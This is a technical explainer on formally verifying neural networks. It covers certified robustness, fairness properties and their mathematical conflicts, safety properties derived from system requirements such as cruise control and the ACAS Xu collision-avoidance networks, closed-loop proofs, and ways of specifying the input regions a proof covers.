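A "certified accuracy" of 66.04% means that, for 6,604 of 10,000 test images, a verifier has proved that the network correctly labels the image and every image in a small neighbourhood around it. This is still a test score, though with a stricter test than usual. The proofs cover a new photograph only if it happens to fall in one of those neighbourhoods. The owner could run a verifier on each new photograph, but nobody has labelled it, so the proof can establish only that nearby images get the same label, which may be wrong.

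The certified radius bounds the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. Researchers usually present it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but an attacker may have already produced the input at the centre. Cullen and colleagues base their case against certified robustness as a security measure on this distinction.

In the lending example, the lender approves a score of 2 or more, which the small network max(0, 2x + 1) gives when x is at least 0.5. An applicant with x = 0.45 should be rejected, but forges the figure as 0.65 and gets the loan. The lender would also approve every application within 0.15 of the forged one, so the forgery has a certificate of radius 0.15, larger than the 0.05 radius for an honest applicant with x = 0.55.

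The certificate still has some use if the lender can limit how far an attacker can shift x. If nobody can shift x by more than 0.1, a radius of 0.15 proves that the lender would also have approved the original application, so any forgery didn't change the decision. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers who stay within the certified distance, but add that the network's answer may still be wrong. Something other than the network has to limit the attacker, such as a check of the applicant's documents.

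They also warn that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, because the certificates show which regions are not worth searching. They want only people with trusted access to the model to see them. In their view, today's guarantees "may provide more security theater than actual security".

Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, as a defender of certification might argue, but they expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other defences. They also argue that managers and other non-technical people will rely on the claims and may misread them, so it is not enough to reply that these are research tools for technical users who know the limits.

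Both answers are predictions about how people will behave. Cullen and colleagues support them with argument and a comparison to privacy guarantees that risk turning into advertising. They don't cite cases in which a certificate led someone to drop a defence. Their mathematical objection, that a constant label may be wrong, is much stronger, but it doesn't apply to a labelled test image, where the property can require the correct label.

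### What individual fairness misses

Individual fairness avoids some of these problems. Khedr and Shoukry's definition covers every pair of admissible applications, so it needs neither known examples nor correct labels. It catches any direct use of the protected attribute, such as the 0.1a that the lender added to the small network. Ladner and colleagues report that at least one competing tool, NNV, can now handle fairness.

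The property misses indirect use of an applicant's group. Suppose the network receives each applicant's postcode but not their group. In group A, 80 of 100 applicants live in the north of the city, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. The network approves everyone from the north and nobody from the south, so it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

If the fairness property compares only applications that differ in group and nothing else, any network that doesn't receive group as an input is individually fair. Both applications give the network the same input, so it produces the same output for both, and no verifier is needed to prove this.

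The lender could let both the postcode and the group vary. The property would then cover a northern applicant from group A paired with a southern one from group B, and the network would fail. To pass, it would have to ignore the postcode. People may want that for a personal loan but not for home insurance, where the postcode also helps predict the risk of flooding.

Income raises the same question, and so does every other feature that differs between the groups on average. If the lender lets all of them vary freely, only a network that gives everybody the same decision can pass, and that network would also pass a robustness check. Someone has to choose which features may affect the outcome. A proof of individual fairness shows that the network follows that choice, but it provides no evidence that the choice was right.

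### Why group fairness needs a model of the population

Group fairness definitions such as demographic parity catch the postcode case because they compare outcomes for whole groups. But a group's approval rate depends on who applies as well as on the network.

The rule of approving every applicant who earns more than 40,000 violated demographic parity because 60% of one group and 30% of the other earned more than that. In a town where 45% of each group does, the same rule, with the same weights, satisfies it. Demographic parity therefore depends on the population as well as the network, so a verifier can check it only if someone supplies a model of the population, meaning a probability for each kind of application.

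The value of the proof then depends on how accurate that model is. Suppose the lender estimates the approval rates from 1,000 past applicants in each group. The estimated gap has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A verifier might prove that the gap is below 5 points for the estimated population while the true gap is 8. The population can also change after the proof, for instance when the lender starts advertising somewhere new.

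### Group definitions that cannot all hold

Even with a perfect model of the population, the lender has to choose a definition of fairness. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay a loan. The rest would default. The share of applicants who would repay is the group's base rate, which is 60% for group A and 30% for group B.

Three requirements all sound reasonable:

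- **Equal approval rates.** The lender approves the same share of each group. This is demographic parity.
- **Equal error rates.** Would-be repayers have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do would-be defaulters.
- **Equal repayment rates.** Among the people who get a loan, the same share repays in both groups.

The table shows three lending policies, with group A's figure first in each pair.

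| Policy | Approved | Repay among the approved | Repayers who get a loan | Defaulters who get a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 56% / 38% | 86% / 63% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% |
| Equal repayment rates | 56% / 28% | 86% / 86% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 6% |
| Equal approval and repayment rates | 28% / 28% | 86% / 86% | 40% / 80% | 10% / 6% |

Under the first policy, the lender approves 48 repayers and 8 defaulters from group A, and 24 repayers and 14 defaulters from group B. The second policy approves 4 defaulters from group B instead of 14, which raises that group's repayment rate to 86%. A would-be defaulter from group A is then 3.5 times as likely to get a loan as one from group B. The third policy approves 24 repayers and 4 defaulters from each group, so a repayer from group A is half as likely to get a loan as one from group B.

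A little algebra shows that cleverer lending cannot remove the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of its repayers who get a loan, and u the share of its defaulters who do. The approval rate is pt + (1 − p)u. If t and u are the same in both groups, the approval rates are equal only when

(p_A − p_B)(t − u) = 0

The base rates differ, so t must equal u. The lender would then approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which defeats the purpose of assessing them.

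Equal error rates also lead to different repayment rates among approved applicants. In each group, the ratio of repayers to defaulters among those approved is pt to (1 − p)u. If both groups have the same t and u, this ratio is (60/40) ÷ (30/70) = 3.5 times as high in one group as in the other. The only useful exception is u = 0, where the lender never approves anyone who will default. Real predictions aren't that good, so equal error rates conflict with each of the other two requirements whenever base rates differ.

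A verifier could prove any one of these properties for a suitable network and population, but the lender must first decide which kind of inequality to accept. The lender must also rely on base rates that are partly guesswork, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

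## Deriving the property from a requirement on the whole system

People may disagree about what makes a loan decision fair, but nobody wants a car to hit the one in front. When a network controls a physical system, the harm is usually clear, and an engineer can work back from it to a property. The engineer names the harm, states as a requirement on the whole system that it must never happen, and calculates what the network has to do for the requirement to hold. (A network that controls nothing, such as a loan model, needs its rules from elsewhere.)

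### Working back from a collision

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance behind another. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses it as a running example, with a front car that drives at constant speed. A simpler version with invented numbers is enough to show the derivation.

The harm to avoid is a collision, so the requirement is that the gap d between the cars, in metres, stays above 0. Let v be the closing speed, the rate in metres per second at which the gap shrinks. Once a second, a network chooses to brake, which lowers v by 5 m/s over the next second, or to coast, which leaves v unchanged.

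When a car brakes from a closing speed of v m/s, the gap to the car ahead shrinks by v²/10 metres before the closing speed reaches zero. At 10 m/s, this is 10 metres. The car can still avoid a collision by braking now if the gap is larger than that; otherwise, the cars will touch no matter what the network does.

Coasting for one second uses up another v metres. It is safe only if the car could still avoid a collision afterwards, which requires d − v > v²/10. The network therefore needs this property:

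for every d and v: if v²/10 < d ≤ v²/10 + v, then the network chooses to brake

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the network must brake at any gap above 10 metres and up to 20 metres.

Suppose the car starts with a gap d above v²/10. The network coasts only when d will still be above v²/10 a second later, and braking leaves the difference d − v²/10 unchanged. The gap therefore stays above v²/10 after every decision, so the cars never touch, however long the trip.

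Local robustness would not have led to this rule. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a network that coasts at every gap above 12 metres is robust around a gap of 16 metres. But coasting for a second from there leaves only 6 metres, and braking needs 10, so the network causes a crash.

### Three lemmas and the embedding gap

Cordeiro and colleagues divide this kind of argument into three lemmas, or intermediate results. For the car, they are:

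1. **The network has its property.** For every list of input numbers in the stated region, the score for braking beats the score for coasting. A verifier proves this.
2. **The property gives the right behaviour in the problem's own terms.** The car brakes whenever the gap in metres is in the range that the rule covers. This lemma is about the code that turns sensor readings into network inputs and scores into commands.
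3. **The behaviour gives the system requirement.** Any controller that brakes in those situations prevents a collision. The calculation with v²/10 proves this.

In symbols, let f be the network, e the code that encodes its inputs, u the code that decodes its outputs, and s the rest of the system. Ξ is the network property, Φ the property in the problem's own terms, and Ψ the system requirement. The lemmas are

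Ξ(f)

for every g: if Ξ(g), then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)

for every h: if Φ(h), then Ψ(s(h))

Here u ∘ g ∘ e means "encode the input, run g, decode the output". Only the first lemma involves the actual network, so engineers who retrain it have to repeat only that proof. Cordeiro and colleagues state the lemmas for a network inside an ordinary program, so for a controller, s must also include the physics.

The second lemma is easy to overlook. Suppose the network expects the gap in units of 100 metres, but the car's software divides the metres by 50. A real gap of 15 metres then reaches the network as 0.3, which stands for 30 metres. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the network may coast at 30 metres, so the car crashes even though the verifier's proof is correct.

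Even correct code leaves what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. The values in the problem have meanings, but the network accepts any real numbers, including many that have no meaning. Their example is an input with two possible values, "yes" and "no", which the software encodes as 0 and 1. An exact precondition would be "x = 0 or x = 1", but each "or" makes verification take much more computation. Ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations. Engineers therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also allows meaningless values such as 0.97.

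A proof over the whole interval covers both real answers, but a counterexample may be a false alarm. For example, the network max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x) returns 0.5 for both "yes" and "no", so the property "the output is at least 0.4" holds for every real answer. A verifier working on the interval would report x = 0.5, where the output is 0, and the engineers might retrain the network unnecessarily. Cordeiro and colleagues know of only one specification language, Vehicle, that lets engineers record the encoding together with the property.

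### The ten properties of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from the earlier examples, is meant for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified aircraft hardware. Engineers then trained 45 networks to approximate the table in less than 3 MB, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe in *Reluplex*.

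The system chooses among 45 networks based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers rounded to nine values. Each network takes five inputs and scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

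Katz and colleagues define and test ten properties for these networks, although Cordeiro and colleagues count nine. The properties came from people who knew the system, since two of Katz's coauthors, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also worked on compressing the table into networks.

Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder (the other aircraft) is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Its precondition is a set of five intervals. The table compares them with the full operating ranges listed in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). Angles are in radians.

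| Input | Full range | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | −π to π | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading, relative to own heading | −π to π | 3.10 to π |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 980 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 960 to 1,200 ft/s |

The postcondition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. Katz and colleagues proved this for 42 networks. They left out the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last for about a minute or more.

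The other properties had mixed results:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 and 4 | 42 each | Proved for all |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 1 each | Proved |
| 7 | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | 1 | False |

The two properties were false for different reasons. Property 8 requires that, when the previous advisory was "weak left" and the vertical separation is large, the network either repeat that advisory or give the all-clear. In the counterexample, the network's output differed from the lookup table's, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct this.

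Property 2 says that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks violated this property, but their behaviour was judged acceptable because they have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The fault was in the property, even though people who knew the system well had written it.

### Why these proofs do not keep aircraft apart

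The intervals of Property 3 describe two aircraft that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart. They will meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. The system's designers count two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally without vertical separation as a near mid-air collision. So at equal altitude, every encounter that Property 3 covers ends in a near mid-air collision, whichever of the five advisories the network gives.

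(The intruder may start slightly to one side or fly at a slight angle, but within these intervals the two effects add up to about 150 feet at most.)

Property 3 is still a sensible check for inconsistent advice, but an advisory that prevents the collision has to come earlier, at distances the property does not cover.

Extending the property to those distances would not be enough either. Suppose the property covers every head-on approach from 20,000 feet, and both aircraft fly at 1,000 feet per second, so they meet after ten seconds. If the network advises "strong left" throughout, its aircraft moves about 2,560 feet to the side. If the network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second, its aircraft moves only about 260 feet and has a near mid-air collision. Yet none of those advisories is "clear of conflict", so each satisfies the property. Genin, Papusha and colleagues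 list this cumulative effect of many decisions among the main difficulties of verifying such systems in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*.

Bak and Tran checked the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They began with the states in which a near mid-air collision has happened and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether an encounter that started outside the system's range of 60,760 feet could lead to one. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded each state to a point on a grid before running the network on it. Whenever this rounded system was unsafe, they refined the grid, until they found near mid-air collisions that also occurred without rounding.

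Bak and Tran found these collisions under assumptions that favoured the networks. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They could prove the rounded system safe only with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

### Proving something about every moment of a journey

A closed-loop property describes how a controller network and the physical system it steers behave together over time. Researchers have three main ways to prove one.

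Reachability analysis computes, one time step at a time, all the states that the system can reach from a set of starting states, and checks that none is harmful. Suppose the car starts with a gap of 30 to 32 metres and a closing speed of 9 to 10 m/s, and that the network coasts whenever the rule allows it. It coasts at first from all these states, so after one second the gap is between 20 and 23 metres. Then a car 20 metres behind and closing at 10 m/s has to brake, while one 23 metres behind and closing at 9 m/s can coast again, so the analysis must follow both possibilities.

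Tools usually replace the exact set of states with a simpler, slightly larger one. The excess can grow with every step until the set includes collisions that could not happen to a real car. A successful proof also covers only the time span the tool has computed. Teuber and colleagues object that the safety of cruise control should not depend on the length of the trip.

A barrier certificate proves safety without a time limit. It is a function of the system's state that is positive in every starting state, zero or negative in every harmful state, and never falls to zero while the system runs. The system can then never reach a harmful state. For the car, d − v²/10 is such a function. It is positive at the start, cannot be positive when the gap is zero, and stays above zero because of the braking rule. The verifier only has to check one decision at a time, but the result holds for the whole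 trip.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. Suppose a drone is x metres above its target height (x is negative if it is below), and a network f changes its height by f(x) = −0.5x metres each second. The distance |x| then halves every second, for example from 8 metres to 4, so it is a Lyapunov function. A verifier could establish this by proving that |x + f(x)| < |x| for every x in the drone's range except 0.

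The two functions prove different properties. A drone with a valid Lyapunov function could still hit a branch on the way to the target height, and a network that always brakes would satisfy the conditions of the car's barrier certificate without getting the car anywhere.

Either function can be hard to find for a realistic system. Some researchers train a second network to act as the function and then verify that network. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues reported that verifying such barrier certificates in continuous time had not scaled beyond simple linear controllers. Kaulen and colleagues have since reported that a new technique in α,β-CROWN can more than halve both the problem size and the running time when verifying Lyapunov functions.

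### Deriving a property from a proven envelope

Teuber and colleagues avoid this search by reusing safety proofs from control theory. They start from a control envelope, a rule already proved correct that specifies which actions are safe in each state. The car's rule about when it may coast is a small envelope. The property they derive from the envelope is that the network always picks a permitted action. If a verifier proves this property, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the network, with no time limit.

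Teuber and colleagues tested the method on networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. The properties they derived had up to 112 distinct conditions, compared with a handful in Property 3. Some conditions were nonlinear, like v²/10 in the car example, and ordinary verifiers accept only linear ones. Simply rewriting the formulas into the form that verifiers accept could have produced up to 39 trillion separate queries, but the algorithm they developed needed about 19,000.

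They studied eight cases, one for each previous advisory, with an intruder in level flight. The two cases where the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one counterexample, the previous advisory told the pilot to climb, the network now advises a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

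The two proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples in both cases when the intruder was also climbing or descending.

The same paper describes a network trained to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of the input space. Teuber and colleagues say that the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of controllers that are safe for unlimited time. Anyone who derives a property from a serious requirement may therefore find that the first network they check doesn't have it.

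### What tools could settle in 2026

A yearly friendly competition tests tools on closed-loop properties. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks. The tools found a proof or a violation for 11 of these, though sometimes for a simplified version. The table gives a selection.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
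| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the front car slows down | All four tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | Reach a target altitude within 5 seconds and stay there | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Airplane | Keep the sideways position and three angles within limits for 2 seconds | Three tools found violations |
| Cart and pole | Balance the pole within 8 seconds and hold it for 2 more | One tool proved it, for starting ranges 40% as wide |
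| Spacecraft docking | Stay below a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool settled it |

The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. In the docking benchmark, the controller appears to work in simulation, but the set of reachable states that the tool CORA computes grows explosively. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, although the spacecraft's motion is fairly simple.

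The training method also had a large effect on verification time in another benchmark, where a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller from ordinary training, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Engineers who know the property before they train the network can use set-based training to make a proof more likely.

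### When the model of the world is wrong

The main objection to closed-loop proofs is that they inherit every error in the model of the environment. The car's rule assumes that braking lowers the closing speed by 5 m/s each second, but on a wet road it might lower it by only 3 m/s. With a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car should be able to avoid a collision under the rule's assumption, because it needs only 10 metres. On the wet road it would need almost 17, so it would hit the car in front at about 5 m/s. The verifier's result about the network is still correct, but the third lemma is false on this road.

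One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses vertical collision avoidance, where the pilot can respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations. When the aircraft starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and another tool, CROWN-Reach, prove that it avoids a near mid-air collision if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. If the pilot always chooses the worst one, both tools find a near mid-air collision.

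In a pendulum-balancing benchmark, three tools modeled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved the requirement. The fourth, immrax, modeled the network as reacting continuously and found a violation.

Checking a system only at intervals can also miss a harm that occurs between checks. Bak and Tran check for collisions once a second, though they say their method could be extended to continuous time. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second could cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks.

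Engineers can respond by proving the requirement for a range of environments. If they assume only that braking lowers the closing speed by at least 3 m/s each second, v²/10 in the rule becomes v²/6. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the network then has to brake from a gap of almost 27 metres instead of 20. This makes the car more cautious on dry roads. If the range of environments is wide enough, the car might have to brake so early that nobody would use the system.

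Engineers can also monitor the system while it runs. ModelPlex, a method that Teuber and colleagues build on, generates conditions for checking each action against the proven envelope. A similar check could compare the car's actual braking with the assumed value. But the monitor can detect weak brakes only after the car has started to brake, which may be too late, so it works best with a safety margin.

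Bak and Tran accept a simple model for a different reason. They argue that a system should at least be safe under ideal conditions, so the collisions they found count against the networks even though real flights don't meet those conditions. A proof of safety under the same conditions would have been much weaker evidence that real flights are safe.

Defenders of these proofs can point out that every test in a simulator also depends on a model of the environment. Seshia and colleagues treat this model as a separate input to verification, alongside the system and the property, which lets other people inspect it and dispute its assumptions.

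These replies work better when the assumptions contain a wrong number than when they leave out an event. Allowing a wider range of braking strengths covers a wet road but not a third car that cuts into the gap, so someone who knows the roads has to think of that case before the proof begins.

### What certifying bodies ask for

Aviation regulators also start from the system. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. In it, EASA asks applicants for "learning assurance", which means planned work to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained model meets its requirements. Applicants must derive those requirements from the requirements on the larger system and define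 the conditions in which the model will operate. In November 2025, EASA published a first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for comment.

EASA treats formal methods as one possible source of this evidence and does not require them. EASA and Collins Aerospace examined their use in a 2023 report, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance*. Its example is a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part, the same task as in the Collins RUL benchmark.

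The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to select and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It describes four kinds of property: stability (whether the output stays the same when the input changes), sensitivity (how much the output varies), relevance (which inputs affect the output most) and reachability (whether the system can reach certain states in its environment). Reachability comes closest to a closed-loop property. For the car, an engineer would still have to identify collision as the state to prevent and derive the braking rule from that.

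## Choosing the inputs the property covers

The calculation behind the braking rule also gave its precondition, which is the exact set of gaps and closing speeds at which the network must brake. If the network received a camera image instead of those two numbers, the engineer would want the rule to cover the operational inputs, meaning the inputs that the network will receive in use. Nobody can calculate that set of images or describe it with a formula over pixels. Any precondition for such a network is therefore a substitute for that set, and it can include too few images or too many.

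If the region is too small, the proof may succeed without covering any input the network will ever receive. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) compares images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Even the two most similar images of the same digit differ by well over 0.05 at some pixel, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Geng and colleagues reported in 2024 that neighbourhoods of radius 0.2 contain none of the MNIST test images.

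A region that is too large can cause false alarms by including meaningless inputs, such as values between "yes" and "no". Suppose a lender's precondition allows any age from 18 to 100 and any working life from 0 to 60 years. These ranges include a 20-year-old who has worked for 50 years. Limiting working life to the applicant's age minus 14 excludes this case. For images, nobody has a list of conditions that separates photographs from static.

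Researchers have four main substitutes. They can specify the changes an input may undergo, train a generator to produce inputs, cover the whole domain, or derive a region from the network itself.

### Naming the change

A named transformation T takes a known image x₀ and a setting t, such as an angle or a brightness, and returns an altered image. The property is

for every t between a and b: f(T(x₀, t)) is the label of x₀

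Suppose T moves a digit sideways by a fraction t of a pixel. Each new pixel is then a mixture of the old pixel and its left-hand neighbour:

new pixel = (1 − t) · old pixel + t · left neighbour

Engineers can add this formula as an extra layer in front of the network, so that the verifier handles a network with a single input, t, which runs from 0 to 1. This shift has the maximum pixel distance, so a pixel neighbourhood large enough to contain the moved digit would cover the whole input space. The transformation covers only a line segment of images.

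Rotation works similarly, but the mixture depends on the sine and cosine of the angle, so the verifier has to bound curved functions. Camera movement is harder still because near objects move further across the picture than distant ones, so computing T requires the distance to everything in the scene.

The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still picks the correct label out of 20 when the camera moves. One of its example radii is 0.01 mm. In an image 56 pixels wide that spans 60 degrees, moving the camera sideways by that much would shift an object a metre away by about 1/2,000 of a pixel. Kaulen and colleagues list 5,376 input numbers for this benchmark, which suggests that the verifier receives a region of pixel values rather than a range of camera positions. If so, the region probably also includes images that no camera position would produce.

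The main advantage of a named transformation, such as rotation, is that people can judge whether its range is reasonable. An engineer can compare the angle with how far a camera can shift in its mount, and anyone can see that 180 degrees is too much for an image of a 6, because the rotation turns it into a 9.

However, the proof covers only the specified changes. Separate proofs for rotation and brightness do not cover an image that is both rotated and darker, unless T includes the combination. Each region also starts from a known image, so these regions will contain hardly any unseen test images. For example, a photograph of another dog is not a rotated version of the known photograph.

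### Letting a generator draw the inputs

Some changes have no convenient formula, such as fog or the wear on a road sign. Engineers can train a second network, a generator G, to produce them from examples. G takes a known image x₀ and a short list of numbers z, and draws an altered image. If μ is a typical value of z for this image, the property is

for every z with ‖z − μ‖ ≤ ε: f(G(x₀, z)) is the label of x₀

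The competition's distribution-shift benchmark has this form. Its generator applies shear, the slant that turns a square into a parallelogram, to handwritten digits, and another network computes μ. The generator and the classifier together form one large network for the verifier. This network has 792 inputs. The image accounts for 784 of them and stays fixed, which apparently leaves only eight numbers to vary. (Shear does have a formula, so someone could check this generator against the real transformation. Nobody could do that for fog.)

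A generator can also work without a starting image. In the cGAN benchmark, it generates a road scene from a given distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. In LinearizeNN, it generates the view from a taxiing aircraft, based on sideways position, heading error and two numbers for the surroundings. A controller network steers by that view. The verifier can therefore cover a range of positions on the taxiway, including ones that nobody photographed.

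The value of these proofs depends on how well the generator's images match what the camera would record. If its training images all came from dry days, the region contains no wet taxiway, and the verifier cannot detect this gap. The generator may also produce scenes that no camera would record, which leads to false alarms.

A mismatch between the requested distance and the picture is harder to spot. Researchers trained the cGAN benchmark's generator together with the network that estimates distances from its pictures. If the generator drew every vehicle too small, the estimator could have learned to treat small vehicles as near. Its estimates would still match the requested distances, so the property would hold, but the estimator would misjudge distances in real photographs.

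The region may not contain any real photograph, because five numbers cannot reproduce the exact noise in each of 1,024 pixels. Engineers can add a small tolerance around every generated image, but they then have to measure how far real photographs lie from the nearest generated one. Anyone who relies on such a proof should ask for that measurement, made on photographs outside the generator's training data.

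### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

A property that covers the whole domain doesn't require a description of the operational inputs. But requiring robustness at every input with a fixed radius forces a classifier to give every image the same label. Letting the radius shrink near the boundary between two labels doesn't solve this.

Suppose the classifier labels one image "1" and another "7", and the domain includes every image in a gradual fade from the first to the second. Let c be the image at the end of the longest initial stretch of the fade in which every image is labelled "1". Images labelled "1" and images with some other label both lie arbitrarily close to c, so the classifier is not robust at c for any radius.

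The argument assumes nothing about the classifier except that it has two labels, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. It does require a connected domain, meaning that one can move between any two inputs without leaving the domain.

The argument does not apply to a domain made of separate pieces. In a small example from Geng and colleagues, the input is two numbers, each either between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 1. The right answer is 1 when exactly one number is in the upper range, and 0 otherwise. Inputs with different right answers are at least 0.4 apart, so a network could be robust at every allowed input for any radius below 0.4. Real photographs of cats and dogs might also form separate pieces, but making use of this would require a description of operational inputs, which nobody has.

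### Robustness where the network is confident

Athavale and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, introduced a version that covers the whole domain but makes an exception for inputs about which the network is unsure. Let conf(x) be the highest score for x, with scores that add up to 1, and let κ be a threshold. The property is

for every x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, then x and x′ get the same label

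Suppose a network takes one input x between 0 and 1 and gives "dog" a score of x and "cat" a score of 1 − x, so it answers "dog" when x is above 0.5. Let ε be 0.1. Without the confidence condition, 0.49 and 0.51 form a counterexample. With κ = 0.6, the property holds because a confident "dog" has x above 0.6, so every input within 0.1 of it is above 0.5 and is also a "dog". The same argument works for cats. With κ = 0.55, the property fails because 0.56 is a confident "dog" but 0.47, which is within 0.1 of it, is a "cat".

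A symmetric version applies only when the network is confident about both inputs. It already holds at κ = 0.55, because the network's output is above 0.55 for a confident "dog" and below 0.45 for a confident "cat". But it is a weaker guarantee, because it allows a small change to turn a confident "dog" into an unsure "cat".

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) presents a verifier called TwoSafe and tests it on both versions. The older tool by Athavale and colleagues uses coarser approximations, so it often reported false counterexamples. In some cases TwoSafe proved the property while the older tool reported a counterexample, and manual checks showed that each of these counterexamples was false.

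The confidence condition has a loophole, because a network that is never confident satisfies the property automatically. Suppose the "dog" score in the example were 0.5 + (x − 0.5)/10. The network would give every input the same label as before, but no score would exceed 0.55. At κ = 0.6, the property would hold for any ε.

Engineers therefore need to report a proof of this property together with the share of operational inputs on which the network's confidence exceeds κ. They can estimate this share from held-out photographs without labelling them. If it is 95%, they can expect a guarantee for about 95% of new photographs, though the network's label may still be wrong. Like other properties that cover the whole domain, this one also applies to images of static. A network may be confident about some of them, and a pair of these can refute the property.

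### Turning a pair of inputs into one query

Two copies of a network, side by side, let an ordinary verifier compare pairs of inputs. Boetius and Leue add two more networks, one to generate the pairs and one to check the outputs. For global robustness in the version that limits changes in the scores, the construction has three parts:

1. **An input network** takes any x in the domain and a list of shifts between −ε and ε. It outputs x and x′, where x′ is x plus the shifts, cut off at the edge of the domain.
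2. **Two copies of f** compute f(x) and f(x′).
3. **A checking network** outputs δ − ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖, which is negative exactly when the scores change by more than δ.

The verifier then only has to prove that the final output is never negative. For f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) on inputs from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the lowest final output is 0, so the property holds. With δ = 0.1, the lowest final output is −0.1, so the property fails.

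The two extra networks need no training, unlike a generator of road scenes. Engineers write the weights by hand, and the networks produce exactly the intended pairs and check because ReLUs can compute minima, maxima and absolute values without error. For monotonicity, the input network sorts the two values of one feature. The confidence condition can probably be encoded this way too if engineers measure confidence by the top score's lead over the second-highest score, since ReLUs can compute that lead exactly.

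The construction doubles the number of free inputs, from 784 to 1,568 for a small digit image, and the verifier must analyse two copies of the network. In 2017, researchers found global robustness infeasible to verify with the tools of the time. Boetius and Leue cite later successes with specialised methods, but in their 2023 paper they leave testing their own construction to future work.

### Mining a region from the network

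The remaining approach bases the precondition on the network's internal units. Each ReLU is on if it outputs a positive number and off if it outputs zero. Bollig's small network computes the larger of two numbers as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and its single ReLU is on exactly when x₁ is larger. The precondition "this unit is on" therefore covers half of all pairs, however far they are from any known example.

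A neural activation pattern lists some units that must be on and some that must be off. Geng and colleagues find one for each label by running the network on all training images with that label and counting how often each unit is on. With a threshold of 0.99, the pattern requires a unit to be on if it is on for at least 99% of the images, and off if it is on for at most 1%. All other units can be on or off.

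They illustrate this with a network of six units and ten training points labeled 0. The second unit is off for eight points and on for two, while each of the other five units has the same state across all ten points. The pattern therefore fixes the states of those five units and leaves the second unconstrained.

The verifier then tries to prove that every input following the pattern gets the pattern's label. Fixing a unit's state also makes the proof easier. A unit that must be on passes its value along, and one that must be off outputs zero, so the verifier no longer has to check both cases.

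The results for the digit 1 show how the threshold matters. The test set has 1,135 images of a 1.

| Threshold | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

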